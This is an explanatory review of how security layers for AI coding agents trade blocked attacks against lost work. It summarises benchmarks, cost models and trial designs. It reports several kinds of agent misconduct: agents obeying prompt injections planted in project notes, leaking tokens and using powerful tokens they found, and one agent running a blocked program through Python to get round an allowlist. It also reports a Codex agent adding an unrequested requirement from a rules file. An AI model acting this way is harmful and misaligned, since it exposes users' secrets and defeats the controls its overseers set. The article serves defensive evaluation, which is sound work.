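Most results so far come from teams that each tested one layer on their own tasks and attacks, so the layers are hard to compare. *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, published in October 2026, tests many layers with one method. Its researchers ran six coding agents with individual protections switched on and off, and measured how many attacks worked and how much of the requested work got done. They are based at universities and a research laboratory in China, and none lists a vendor of the agents as an employer.

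### What 40 harnesses offer

The researchers first surveyed 40 harnesses, 27 of them open-source. They sorted the security features into ten mechanisms and rated every harness on each one, which produced 400 ratings. Three language models and two people made each rating independently, using documentation, command-line help and any available source code. At least three of the five agreed in 382 cases, and the human researchers settled the other 18.

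A mechanism was present in 205 cases, absent in 83 and unknown in 112. More than half of the ratings for closed-source products were unknown. For example, the researchers couldn't tell whether any of the 13 closed-source harnesses filters out prompt injections.

Of the 205 confirmed mechanisms, 109 (53%) are off until the user turns them on. This figure makes the default settings look laxer than they are because it includes auto-approval and read-only mode. Auto-approval removes a protection, and it is off by default in 26 of the 30 harnesses that have it. Read-only mode is off by default in 30 of 31, as it must be for the agent to edit code. Among the other eight types of mechanism, 53 of 144 (37%) are off by default.

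### Traps in ordinary tasks

The researchers then tested nine of the mechanisms on 23 coding tasks. They left out audit logging because it records actions without stopping them.

In one task, the agent has to write code that retries failed jobs after a delay. The project's maintenance notes falsely describe emptying the job queue as necessary, and its release notes include a request for a secret build token. The agent can finish the task without doing anything the attacker wants. Nine automatic checks cover the requested work, and five others cover the attack. The checks inspect files, databases, recorded events and whatever reached the attacker's server, so they don't depend on the agent's report.

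All six harnesses used the same model, GLM-5.2, and ran each task ten times per setting. That came to 2,500 trials, averaging about 14 minutes each.

MCP permissions limit which external tools the agent may call. Project trust controls whether the harness loads a repository's own settings, instructions and programs. In the table, attack success and task completion are shares of checks, so 90% completion means nine-tenths of the checks on the requested work passed, not that the agent finished nine out of ten tasks.

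| Mechanism (harnesses compared) | Attack success, off | Attack success, on | Task completion, off | Task completion, on | Input tokens when on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-approval (6) | 29.2% | 95.6% | 77.1% | 95.4% | −14% |
| Network isolation (6) | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% | +42% |
| Read-only mode (6) | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% | −46% |
| Project trust (5) | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100% | 80.0% | −2% |
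| Prompt-injection filter (1) | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% | +44% |
| Command allowlist (6) | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% | +127% |
| Path restriction (4) | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% | +126% |
| MCP permissions (6) | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% | +27% |
| Command denylist (4) | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% | +7% |

The token column covers only harnesses with totals for both settings. Its two largest increases each come mostly from one product. Without gptme, path restriction would add only 4%, and Claude Code accounts for two-thirds of the increase under the command allowlist. The totals also include text the provider had already cached, which usually costs less. The researchers don't report running time by setting.

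The table can't be used to rank the mechanisms, because each was tested on different tasks and attacks. For example, attacks rarely worked in the read-only tasks even without protection, so read-only mode had little to prevent.

#### One reviewer, six different results

When auto-approval was off, a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered the agent's permission requests. The first row therefore compares having a model reviewer with having none, and doesn't show how well a developer would review the requests.

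Review lowered task completion by 18.3 points on average, but the drop varied greatly between harnesses. In Gemini CLI, turning review on cut successful attack checks from 60 of 60 to 2, while completed work fell only from 126 of 130 checks to 123. In Qwen Code, review stopped every attack but cut completed work almost in half, from 123 checks to 65. In Codex, review barely reduced completed work but let through 49 of 60 attacks. The reviewer used the same model and criteria each time, so the differences probably come from which actions each harness sends for review and what the agent does after a refusal.

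### When the attack and the job need the same permission

Network isolation stopped nearly every attack but lowered task completion by 24.5 points. All but one of the 162 additional failed checks covered work that required the network. Of the 480 checks on the code itself, 437 passed without isolation and 436 passed with it.

One of the two network tasks was to repair a project's list of dependencies and install them from a package registry. The attacker had added a script that would run during installation and send data to an outside server. With isolation on, Claude Code couldn't reach the registry to download the package, so the script never ran, but the task also failed. An egress allowlist containing only the registry might have allowed the installation while blocking the data theft, because the script sent the data to a different server.

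So the 24.5-point loss applies to tasks that need the network. A developer who downloads the packages before cutting the connection, as OpenAI's cloud version of Codex does, might lose very little.

The amount of work lost in read-only mode also depends on the job. In a task to build a food-ordering system, completion fell from 82.3% to 24.5% because the agent couldn't save its work. In a task to audit a bike-dispatch system, it fell only from 54.2% to 50.0%. Read-only mode may therefore suit an agent that reviews code, but it makes little sense for one that has to fix a bug.

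Project trust lost 20 points of completed work only because Gemini CLI refused to start in a folder marked as untrusted and so failed every check. The other four harnesses completed all the work with the protection on, while attack success fell from 75.8% to 50.4%.

### When the attack has another route

A command allowlist lowered task completion by only 1.5 points, but half of the attack checks still succeeded. In one task, the agent had to write a command-line argument parser, and planted notes told it to run an unauthorised checking program. Qwen Code's allowlist rejected the program. After finishing the real work, the agent ran the same program through Python, which was on the list. Rules such as `Bash(python:*)` have this weakness, and here the agent found the workaround without the attacker's help. In another trial, it completed the same task without running the program.

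With the allowlist on, 129 of 180 attack checks across all six harnesses succeeded in the parser task, compared with 51 of 180 in a table-formatting task. Without the allowlist, nearly all succeeded in both tasks.

The average for path restriction is even less informative. Codex and gptme stopped every attack. Claude Code failed 39 of 40 attack checks with or without the restriction, and Qwen Code's failures fell from 37 to 36. The traps told agents to run helper programs that changed files outside the permitted folders. Codex's restriction is its operating-system sandbox, which also covers any program a command starts. The researchers don't explain why Claude Code and Qwen Code failed, but a rule that covers only the harness's own file tools would let helper programs write anywhere.

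MCP permissions worked when the attack needed a tool that the task didn't. In an email-validation task, successful attack checks fell from 53 of 60 to none. In a task to reconcile case records, where the attacker had planted false records in the database, attack success fell only from 82% to 77%, because the agent could make the harmful changes with tools it was still allowed to use.

The command denylist appears to offer the best trade-off in the table between security and completed work, but this result comes from one task. In that task, a planted instruction to copy a signing key into a report worked in 100 of 120 checks without the denylist and 3 of 120 with it. In the other task, the agent never followed the instruction to delete a database table under any setting. Completed work rose with the denylist partly because reports no longer contained the stolen key, so the denylist prevented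 damage to the work rather than helping the agent do it. Denylists also vary in what they cover. The one built into gptme, which users can't switch off, let the attack through in 24 of 30 checks in the signing-key task.

gptme was the only agent that could be compared with its prompt-injection filter on and off. Attacks succeeded in 16 of 60 checks without the filter and 14 with it. The filter looks for phrases typical of injections, but the traps read like routine project instructions.

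### What the trials leave out

Every trial contained a trap, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much a protection reduces the work agents complete when there is no attack. In that case, the denylist's 5-point gain would probably shrink or disappear. Some losses might shrink too, because agents wouldn't waste effort on planted requests that a layer then refuses.

The trials tested most mechanisms on only two tasks. Repeating the tasks ten times shows how consistently the agents behaved, but doesn't make them more representative of coding in general. The trials were also too short to include the work of updating rules as a project changes.

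The results depend on the model tested, GLM-5.2, which often followed the planted instructions. In Anthropic's commissioned test of Claude models, attacks almost never worked even with the checks off, which left few successful attacks for a protection to prevent.

The attackers didn't adapt to the protections either. Each comparison used the same attack with the protection on and off. A real attacker who expected a command allowlist could tell the agent to use Python from the start. The 50% attack success under the allowlist, and even the near-zero rates in other rows, could understate how often an attacker who studies the defence would succeed.

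### One policy for a task, or one for each agent

The CapScope experiment gives a closer look at how precise a policy needs to be. Bouras and colleagues compared four authorisation policies on the same repair tasks, with 75 runs of each:

| Policy | Runs in which the attack worked | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| One fixed denylist for all tasks | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
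| Permissions written for the task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope's separate permissions for each agent | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The denylist covered familiar dangers such as `sudo`, `rm -rf` and files containing secrets. It made almost no difference, because the attacks used ordinary operations inside the project. The denylist in *HarnessSecurity-Bench* had the opposite result, probably because the attacks there needed something on the list.

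Permissions written for the task helped more, and giving each agent its own permissions stopped most of the remaining attacks without reducing the number of repairs. The last three successful attacks came through `AGENTS.md`, a project instruction file that the harness loads automatically. The coordinating agent, which requests permissions for the other agents, usually reads this file, so text planted there may influence its requests.

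CapScope failed seven repairs. Only two failed because the initial policy left out a necessary permission. In two others, the test-running agent proposed the right edit, but it never reached the agent that could make it. The other three passed their tests but ran out of time.

The extra time is a larger drawback. On average, runs with CapScope took more than twice as long as runs with unrestricted agents. Five runs that hit the 15-minute limit raised CapScope's average, and its median was 208 seconds. Agents proposed the planted action in 34 runs, and more than once in 27 of them. A person might have stopped these retries. Every run contained an attack, so the experiment doesn't show how much CapScope would slow agents down without one.

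The agents used a different model, Qwen3.5-flash, and these attacks didn't adapt either. The gap between 33 and 3 successful attacks is good evidence for separating permissions in this kind of workflow. The small differences in completed repairs could easily be due to chance.

### A rules file and a gate

A team can write limits in a rules file that the agent reads when it starts work, instead of enforcing them. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026), an independent researcher, set out to compare such a file with an enforced gate. Dhuri registered the hypotheses and deposited the analysis code before running the experiment. For the experiment, Dhuri turned off the agents' own permission prompts.

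Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, the last running a DeepSeek model, faced four temptations:

- A service refuses a request, but the documentation mentions an old route marked "do not use".
- The agent's token doesn't work, and the project contains a more powerful one and a destructive shortcut.
- A planted instruction tells the agent to send its token to another address.
- A project file recommends an invented package that the task doesn't need.

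The first two involve no attacker, so they test for overeager actions. For the first three, the gate was an ordinary filter with a fixed list of forbidden requests, placed in front of a mock service.

Agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, and the gate blocked all of them. OpenCode was the agent in all five runs. Three of the five had no rules file and two had one, and two of the five involved no attacker. In another 45 runs with a neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7, and the service itself refused them in 3 of those 7.

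The experiment can't show whether the rules file reduced attempts. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, the runs with the rules file and the runs with no file always had the gate in place for the first three temptations. The difference of three attempts against two is also too small to be meaningful. The file may still have had some effect. In one test without it, OpenCode used a powerful token it had found in the project in all five runs. When the file was present, no such token reached the service, though the gate had to block one attempt.

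The file also hurt Codex's performance on a separate set of coding tasks, where its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The file included an instruction to require an idempotency key, a code that prevents a repeated request from taking effect twice. Codex added this requirement to parts of the program where the task hadn't requested it, and the hidden tests then failed. The other three agents' scores in this part of the study changed by less than 2.5 points. Dhuri wrote the file, the tasks and the tests, and accepts that Codex's reading of the instruction was defensible. Better wording might have avoided the loss, but the effect of a written rule still depends on how each model interprets it.

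A gate doesn't have that problem, but someone has to list the forbidden requests in advance. Dhuri could do this because the service was small and artificial. Because of the script error, the study also can't show how much legitimate work the gate prevented.

### How often the danger arises

Hijacking succeeded far more often in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The paper's test system, GrantBox, connects agents to 122 real tools for managing cloud services, databases, email and files. While an agent works on a legitimate request, it encounters a malicious one with a plausible reason attached. Zhang and colleagues ran 500 attacks on each of four models in each of two modes, with no added defences.

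On average, 84.8% of the attacks succeeded. The rate was 90.55% for agents that chose each step as they went and 79.05% for those that planned first. Planning helped three of the four models but not DeepSeek-v3. Attacks that tampered with a user's workspace, for example by mislabelling unfinished tasks, usually worked best. Models were more likely to object to destructive requests, but those requests still succeeded most of the time.

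GrantBox and Dhuri's study differ in their models, tools and attacks, so neither rate applies to agents in general. GrantBox's models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are older than the Claude and OpenAI models Dhuri tested. The choice of model may matter a great deal. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Claude Code with GLM-5.2 and auto-approval failed all 60 attack checks. In Dhuri's study, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 gave in to none of the temptations in 60 runs, although these differed from the benchmark's attacks.

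A perfect gate would have blocked forbidden attempts in about 6 of every 100 runs in Dhuri's gated tests, and about 85 of every 100 attacks in GrantBox. It would take the same work to maintain in both cases. Nearly every run also contained a trap, which ordinary coding tasks presumably don't. The number of incidents a layer prevents is

tasks × share of tasks with a trap × (attack success without the layer − attack success with it)

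Suppose a team gives its agents 1,000 tasks that need the network, and 10 of them contain a trap like those in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*. If the benchmark's rates for checks also held for whole attacks, network isolation would prevent about six successful attacks, but it could reduce completed work by about a quarter across all 1,000 tasks, including the 990 with no trap. A command denylist would prevent about four attacks with no measured loss of work, as long as the attackers used commands on the list.

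## What evidence would justify the friction

Whether preventing six attacks is worth a quarter of a team's output depends on how much damage each attack would have done. Researchers rarely measure the damage prevented and the output lost in the same unit. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that the largest group of papers on agent defences discusses cost only in words or in theory. Other papers report figures, but their workloads differ too much for a ranking to mean much.

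### A break-even rule

A layer pays for itself when

frequency of harmful actions × share the layer prevents × average loss > interruptions + blocked work + delay + upkeep

Both sides have to cover the same amount of work. Every value in the example below is an assumption. The number of prompts comes from OpenAI's illustration, in which 720 of 10,000 agent actions would have interrupted the user.

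- A developer takes 15 seconds to answer each prompt, so 720 prompts take three hours. At $100 an hour, that costs $300.
- Blocked work, delay and upkeep add $100, for a total of $400.
- One action in 100,000 would do serious harm if nobody stopped it, so 10,000 actions contain 0.1 harmful actions on average.
- Developers stop 20% of the harmful actions, somewhat more than the 13.6% that Anthropic's paid testers stopped.

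The prompts then prevent 0.02 harmful actions per 10,000 actions, so they break even if the average harmful action would cause a $20,000 loss ($400 ÷ 0.02).

| Average loss from a harmful action | Loss the prompts prevent | Cost of the prompts | Do they pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $10 | $400 | No |
| $5,000 | $100 | $400 | No |
| $20,000 | $400 | $400 | They break even |
| $200,000 | $4,000 | $400 | Yes |

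The prompts waste money if the agent can only damage files the developer has backed up, but they may be worth their cost if it can delete a customer database. The frequency of harm matters just as much, and teams know it less well. If only one action in a million were harmful, the break-even loss would rise to $200,000.

Some evidence on the 15 seconds comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which Yan timed people without software backgrounds as they supervised 18 simulated actions. Those who had to allow or deny each action spent 142 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per prompt. At that speed, 720 prompts would take 95 minutes, and the break-even loss would fall to about $13,000. But the prompts described everyday actions in plain language, and the timing doesn't include the minutes a programmer may need to get back into interrupted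 work.

The same people blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task, far more than Anthropic's testers did. An unrequested airport lounge pass is probably easier to judge than a line of shell code. The share prevented can therefore vary at least fourfold with the setting, so a team can't safely use a figure from someone else's experiment.

The share should also count only what a layer adds to the layers already in place. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's tester study, people refused only 6 that the model reviewer had allowed. A team that already had that reviewer would prevent another 0.6% of harmful actions by adding the $400 of prompts. The average loss would have to exceed about $700,000 for the prompts to be worth their cost.

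#### When cost and protection move together

The rule treats the share prevented as fixed, but more prompts may reduce it. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who judges perfectly up to a limit and then becomes less reliable with each further request. The simulation used 125 agent actions, most of them hard to judge. With a limit of 25 requests, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the guard sent every action to the reviewer, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of them. Turan assumed how reliability declines rather than measuring it in people, so the percentages aren't estimates for real teams. But the simulation shows how extra prompts could take more of a reviewer's time while stopping fewer dangerous actions.

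Turan's results also depend heavily on the assumed loss. He counted a missed catastrophe as 50 times worse than a false alarm. With that ratio and reviewers who never tired, the policy with the lowest loss was to send almost everything to a person. He acknowledges that a less extreme ratio would have changed the answer.

The volume of work can also change whether a safeguard is needed and whether it is enough. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) gives an invented example of a company whose system issues refunds. One refund in a hundred is unsafe and costs $200, and the company will tolerate $300,000 of losses a year. At 300 refunds a day, it would lose $219,000 a year without any reviewers, so it needs none. At 1,644 a day, it has to stop about 75% of the unsafe refunds to stay within its limit. Its reviewers can check only 600 a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they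 see, so they stop 31% overall. A team that tests approval prompts on a few agents and then runs dozens could also end up with more prompts than its reviewers can check.

Setup costs, by contrast, fall per task as the number of tasks grows. If a developer spends a 40-hour week configuring a sandbox, the setup costs $4,000 at the same rate of $100 an hour. That is $400 per task over 10 tasks, but $4 per task over 1,000.

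### Rare and very large losses

An average is hard to estimate when most of it comes from a few events. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 incidents cost $100 each, and the other one costs $30 million because it exposes every customer's data. The average is then about $30,100, enough to justify the prompts in the example above. But a team that reviews 100 incidents has a 90% chance of finding only $100 incidents. In that case, it would conclude that the prompts save $2 for every $400 they cost.

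A team can estimate the worst case from what its agent can reach, which is faster than waiting for more of its own data. An agent with a production password could cause a $30 million loss even if no agent has done so yet. Removing the password removes that loss from the calculation, however likely it was.

Even a correct average loss can understate the value of protection, because it counts a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $30 million the same as a certain loss of $30,000. A company with $5 million in the bank could pay $30,000 but wouldn't survive losing $30 million. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), which models how much AI a firm deploys and how much it spends on security, therefore treats expected loss as a lower bound for organisations with ordinary attitudes to risk. In the model, a firm does best not to deploy AI at all if its breach losses would be severe enough. For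 a coding agent, this could mean keeping it away from one system and using it freely everywhere else.

The person who configures the agent may also not bear the loss. If a developer's agent leaks customer records, the customers suffer much of the harm, while the developer would have had to answer the prompts. A calculation that includes only the effects on the developer will favour too little protection.

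### What the field evidence can show

#### 25% more pull requests

Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, but it doesn't say whether it compared them with other users or with their own earlier output.

Either way, these developers or their employers chose to adopt auto mode. People who switch early may already use agents more, or have work that suits long unattended runs. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro describes running three or four sessions in parallel. He once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. Someone who works like this would probably produce more than a cautious colleague under any setting that let the agent keep going.

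Using agents more may by itself raise the number of merged pull requests. Salerno and colleagues cite a field study at Microsoft in which adopting Claude Code or GitHub's command-line agent was associated with a lasting increase in merged pull requests. They also cite research that found pull requests co-written with AI were merged faster and with fewer recorded reviews than those written by people alone. A higher count may therefore include work that reviewers examined less closely, and some of it may need fixing later.

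The 25% difference suggests that removing prompts doesn't hurt output. Removing them could plausibly increase it, since Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. If removing prompts caused even a fifth of the difference, it would add 5% to a developer's output, or about two hours of work in a 40-hour week. Stopped agents would then waste more time than people spend reading prompts. But nobody can determine the true fraction from a comparison of volunteers.

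Developers' own impressions aren't enough to show how much the friction slows them down. Wu and colleagues cite a trial in which experienced open-source developers believed AI tools had sped them up, although they took 19% longer to finish their tasks. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown may not apply to current agents, but the developers' misjudgment is still a good reason to time the work.

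#### Serious harm in 6.3% and 2.4% of flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the safety of manual approval and auto mode. In May and June 2026, it collected Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that allow it to use their data. A model then graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" here means at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database.

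These percentages don't give the rate of harm per session, because that also depends on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Anthropic doesn't publish those numbers. Here is an invented case in which auto mode has the lower percentage but more harm:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions (invented) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions (invented) | 1,000 | 3,000 |
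| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Harmful sessions found | 63 | 72 |

The ranking reverses if the systems flag auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as sessions in the other group. That might happen because the agent does more in each auto mode session, which gives it more chances to trigger a flag. The bias could also go the other way. Harm that no system flagged is missing from both groups.

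The two groups probably did different work as well. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each tool call himself when a session touches production infrastructure. If others do the same, manual sessions contain more opportunities for production-level harm, which partly explains their higher percentage.

Using a model as the grader is a smaller problem if the model makes the same mistakes in both groups. Its grades could still distort the comparison if the transcript reveals which mode was on, or if it is unclear whether an approved action counts as one the user requested. Anthropic doesn't report how often people agreed with the grades.

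In these figures, serious unrequested harm occurred even in sessions where a person was approving actions. The difference between the groups held at every severity level Anthropic tested and was in the same direction as in the tester study. But we can't conclude from it that switching a given team to auto mode would cut its serious incidents by more than half.

#### Incidents without a denominator

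Counts of public incidents are even harder to interpret. Of the 290 damage reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 97 involved Claude Code, 61 Codex and 28 Copilot. Claude Code's rate of reported damage would be more than three times Copilot's if the two had the same number of sessions, but only about a third of Copilot's if Claude Code had ten times as many. Reporting habits also affect the counts, since 205 of the reports came from GitHub's public issue pages, where a product that handles complaints privately will appear less often.

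When protection works, there is also no damage to report. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. In one, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs on a computing cluster), which would have destroyed training in progress on hundreds of GPUs. The example shows how large a loss can be, but not how often such attempts occur or how many the reviewer missed.

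The choice of denominator can change the result even when the data are complete. If removing approval prompts makes each session three times as long, incidents per session may rise while incidents per completed task fall. Incidents per completed task are usually the fairer measure, since developers want finished work.

### Why a trial can't just count incidents

A randomised trial would remove the problem of self-selection, but serious incidents are probably too rare for most companies to count. Suppose they occur in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, and a researcher wants to know whether a layer halves the rate. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, the number of sessions each group needs is approximately

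*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the halving if it is real. With *p*₁ = 0.0001 and *p*₂ = 0.00005, each group needs about 470,000 sessions.

Even then, the trial would compare only about 47 incidents with about 24. With 100 developers in each group, each running ten sessions every working day, the trial would take almost two years. Anthropic replaced the model behind its reviewer and rewrote some of the reviewer's rules within months, so the trial's result would apply to a version no longer in use.

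The required sample grows when sessions resemble each other. Developers on one team share code, settings and habits, so a thousand of their sessions contain less information than a thousand from unrelated teams. To account for this, statisticians multiply the required sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of sessions per team and ρ is how strongly outcomes within a team correlate. With 1,000 sessions per team and a correlation of 0.001, the required sample roughly doubles.

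A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. If a team has no incidents in *n* independent sessions, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) uses this formula to show that after 12 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 22%, and that lowering this limit to 1% takes 299 trials without a failure. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 sessions without an incident.

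### A study that could be run

A more practical study would measure each part of the break-even rule separately. Planted tests can measure the share of harmful actions a layer prevents, because the researchers decide how many harmful actions occur. Researchers can measure the friction during ordinary work. Only the frequency of real harm takes hundreds of thousands of sessions to measure. To make that possible, vendors would have to publish how many sessions and tasks each permission setting had and how many serious incidents they confirmed.

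#### Assignment and layers

Researchers could recruit 40 teams of about ten developers and randomly assign 20 teams to each of two permission settings for three months. They should assign whole teams because developers often share settings files and copy each other's habits. Because teams differ greatly, the researchers could also record a month of normal work beforehand and compare each team's later output with it.

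Assignment also has to stay random until the end of the study. Yan began with random assignment but later put all new recruits in one group to even up the group sizes. The later recruits might have differed from the earlier ones, so Yan also had to report the results for the randomised sample alone.

Each comparison should change only one layer. For example, both groups might use a sandbox, while one group answers the remaining prompts and the other uses a model reviewer. A later round could keep the better option and add a network allowlist.

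*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) shows why it matters to test limits in steps. The team, from the company Accomplish AI, ran 12 models on 89 command-line tasks under increasingly strict limits, without any attacks. Under the strictest limits, every model completed fewer tasks, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and cost more to run, by 16% to 167%. With GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex, completion fell from 71.9% to 56.6% when the agent lost administrator rights, and then to 53.9% when the team also restricted the network, files and remaining privileges. Testing only the strictest setting would not have shown that most of the drop came from removing administrator rights.

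However, their last step changed several limits at once, so the results don't separate the effect of the network limits from that of the file limits. Davidovich and colleagues also found that the strictest policy made seven of the 89 tasks impossible. A study should list such tasks separately, because even a better model can't complete them unless the policy changes.

#### Planted tests and attackers

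Each developer would face one harmless planted test a month, on their own projects. A test might use a decoy password that only triggers an alert when used, or an issue containing instructions for the agent to upload a file to a server the researchers control. Developers would agree in advance to unannounced tests. The tests have to be rare, because people who expect frequent tests will read more carefully than usual.

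With 200 developers in each group, three months would give 600 tests per group. That is enough to distinguish a layer that stops 60% of the planted actions from one that stops 50%, even if similarities within teams raise the number of tests needed by half. Counting real incidents instead would require 470,000 sessions.

The researchers should also plant unusual but legitimate requests to see whether a layer refuses them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a smaller experiment with both unsafe and legitimate requests. Each of its 80 unpaid volunteers used one of four interfaces to make 12 approval decisions, and the experiment recorded each decision and how long it took. Two of the interfaces showed the same facts in different arrangements, so a difference in results between them would come from the arrangement alone.

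The researchers could tune every layer to the same limit on false blocks, such as at most 1% of harmless actions, before comparing miss rates, so that no layer scores better just by refusing more of everything. For layers that ask a person instead of refusing, they would fix the number of prompts, as Kolluri and colleagues do when they compare agents by how many approvals each one needs.

A separate group of attackers would work on copies of the projects, where they can't harm the teams. They would know how each layer works and have the same time and number of attempts against each one. They could revise failed attacks and try again. Their results would show how much protection a layer still provides once attackers have studied it, which a fixed set of planted tests can't measure.

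Srivastava proposes that teams credit a control only with the effectiveness that live tests support at the lower end of the margin of error. A layer that catches 20 of 20 planted attacks would then get credit for catching 86% of attacks, not 100%.

#### Work, time and people who switch the layer off

To measure output, the researchers should count merged pull requests and check a month later how many the team has reverted or had to repair. They can use logs to measure how long agents wait for approval, how often they retry a blocked action and how long people take to answer. Administrators should record the hours they spend on rules and exceptions. A short survey is still useful for what logs don't record. Wu and colleagues found that many developers thought agents had reduced their workload but still considered supervising them mentally demanding.

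Some developers will turn the layer off or find a way around it. Zhong and colleagues describe how repeated requests to rerun blocked commands outside a sandbox push users to disable it. The main analysis should keep these developers in the group they started in. If a strict sandbox stops 90% of planted attacks when it is on, but 40% of developers disable it and nothing else protects them, it stops about 54% of attacks across the whole group. A milder layer that stops 70% and that everyone leaves on would protect the group better, but an analysis that left out the developers who disabled the sandbox would wrongly rank the sandbox higher.

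### Who should have to prove their case

Because the evidence is so thin, the choice of default depends largely on who has to supply it. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and Codex's is on, so if Anthropic and OpenAI both required proof before changing their defaults, the lack of evidence would leave both settings as they are.

One view is that nobody should impose friction without a measured benefit. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* states the general principle: "Inconclusive results are not positive evidence." Developers deal with the friction every day, while the benefit may exist only in theory. A useless layer can also do harm by adding to approval fatigue or giving people a reason to disable better protections. Approval prompts were the standard safeguard before anyone tested how many dangerous commands people would refuse,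 and later tests were discouraging.

But that paper applies the principle to people who claim that an AI system saves enough labour to justify its cost, and Srivastava applies a similar test to people who want to give an AI system more authority. Under either rule, a team that wanted to remove a limit would also have to prove that doing so was safe.

The opposing view is that a limit should be mandatory wherever an agent could cause a loss nobody can undo. A team can recover from a slow afternoon, but it can't take back a leaked key or restore a destroyed database that had no backup. Waiting for proof is also unrealistic if it takes 470,000 sessions to detect a halving of the risk, and the incidents that supply the proof are the ones the limit should have prevented. Some developers seem to want this trade-off. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents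 more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for agents with clear bounds, visible actions or reversible effects.

One problem with this view is that many actions cannot be undone. Nobody can unsend an email or withdraw a package that others have downloaded, and almost any network request could leak data. If each of these needs approval, the developer is back to clicking through prompts. Mandatory limits may also be weak. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's high-stakes changes to production themselves, although its testers missed most dangerous commands. That advice makes sense if people examine one important change much more carefully than a routine prompt, but the study didn't test this.

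Making more actions reversible would narrow the disagreement. YoloFS does this for file changes by holding them back until the user has reviewed them. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly damaged files. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of them, and the user could still reject it in the other 3. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS completed 99% and needed 0.4 user interactions per task, compared with 98% and 0.9 for ordinary Claude Code. The damaged projects had at most 41 lines of code, and YoloFS can't reverse changes to a remote database. For local files, though, it avoids much of the trade-off between keeping files safe and interrupting the user less.

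The evidence needed could also depend on how much friction a layer adds. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a layer that learns checks from an agent's past failures. In an experiment with 100 coding tasks, it cut abnormal runs by 61.4% and added less than half a cent and four seconds to an average run. A team risks little by turning on a layer with so little friction after a brief trial, even though abnormal runs aren't necessarily harmful. Network isolation that could prevent a quarter of the work needs much stronger evidence, unless the agent can reach something the team could never replace.

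Whoever has the burden of proof needs new evidence when the agent's powers grow. Srivastava doesn't count results from a supervised system as evidence for an unsupervised one, or results from a system with little authority as evidence for one with more. A team that has tested its layers with a developer watching would have to repeat the planted tests before letting the agent run unattended overnight.
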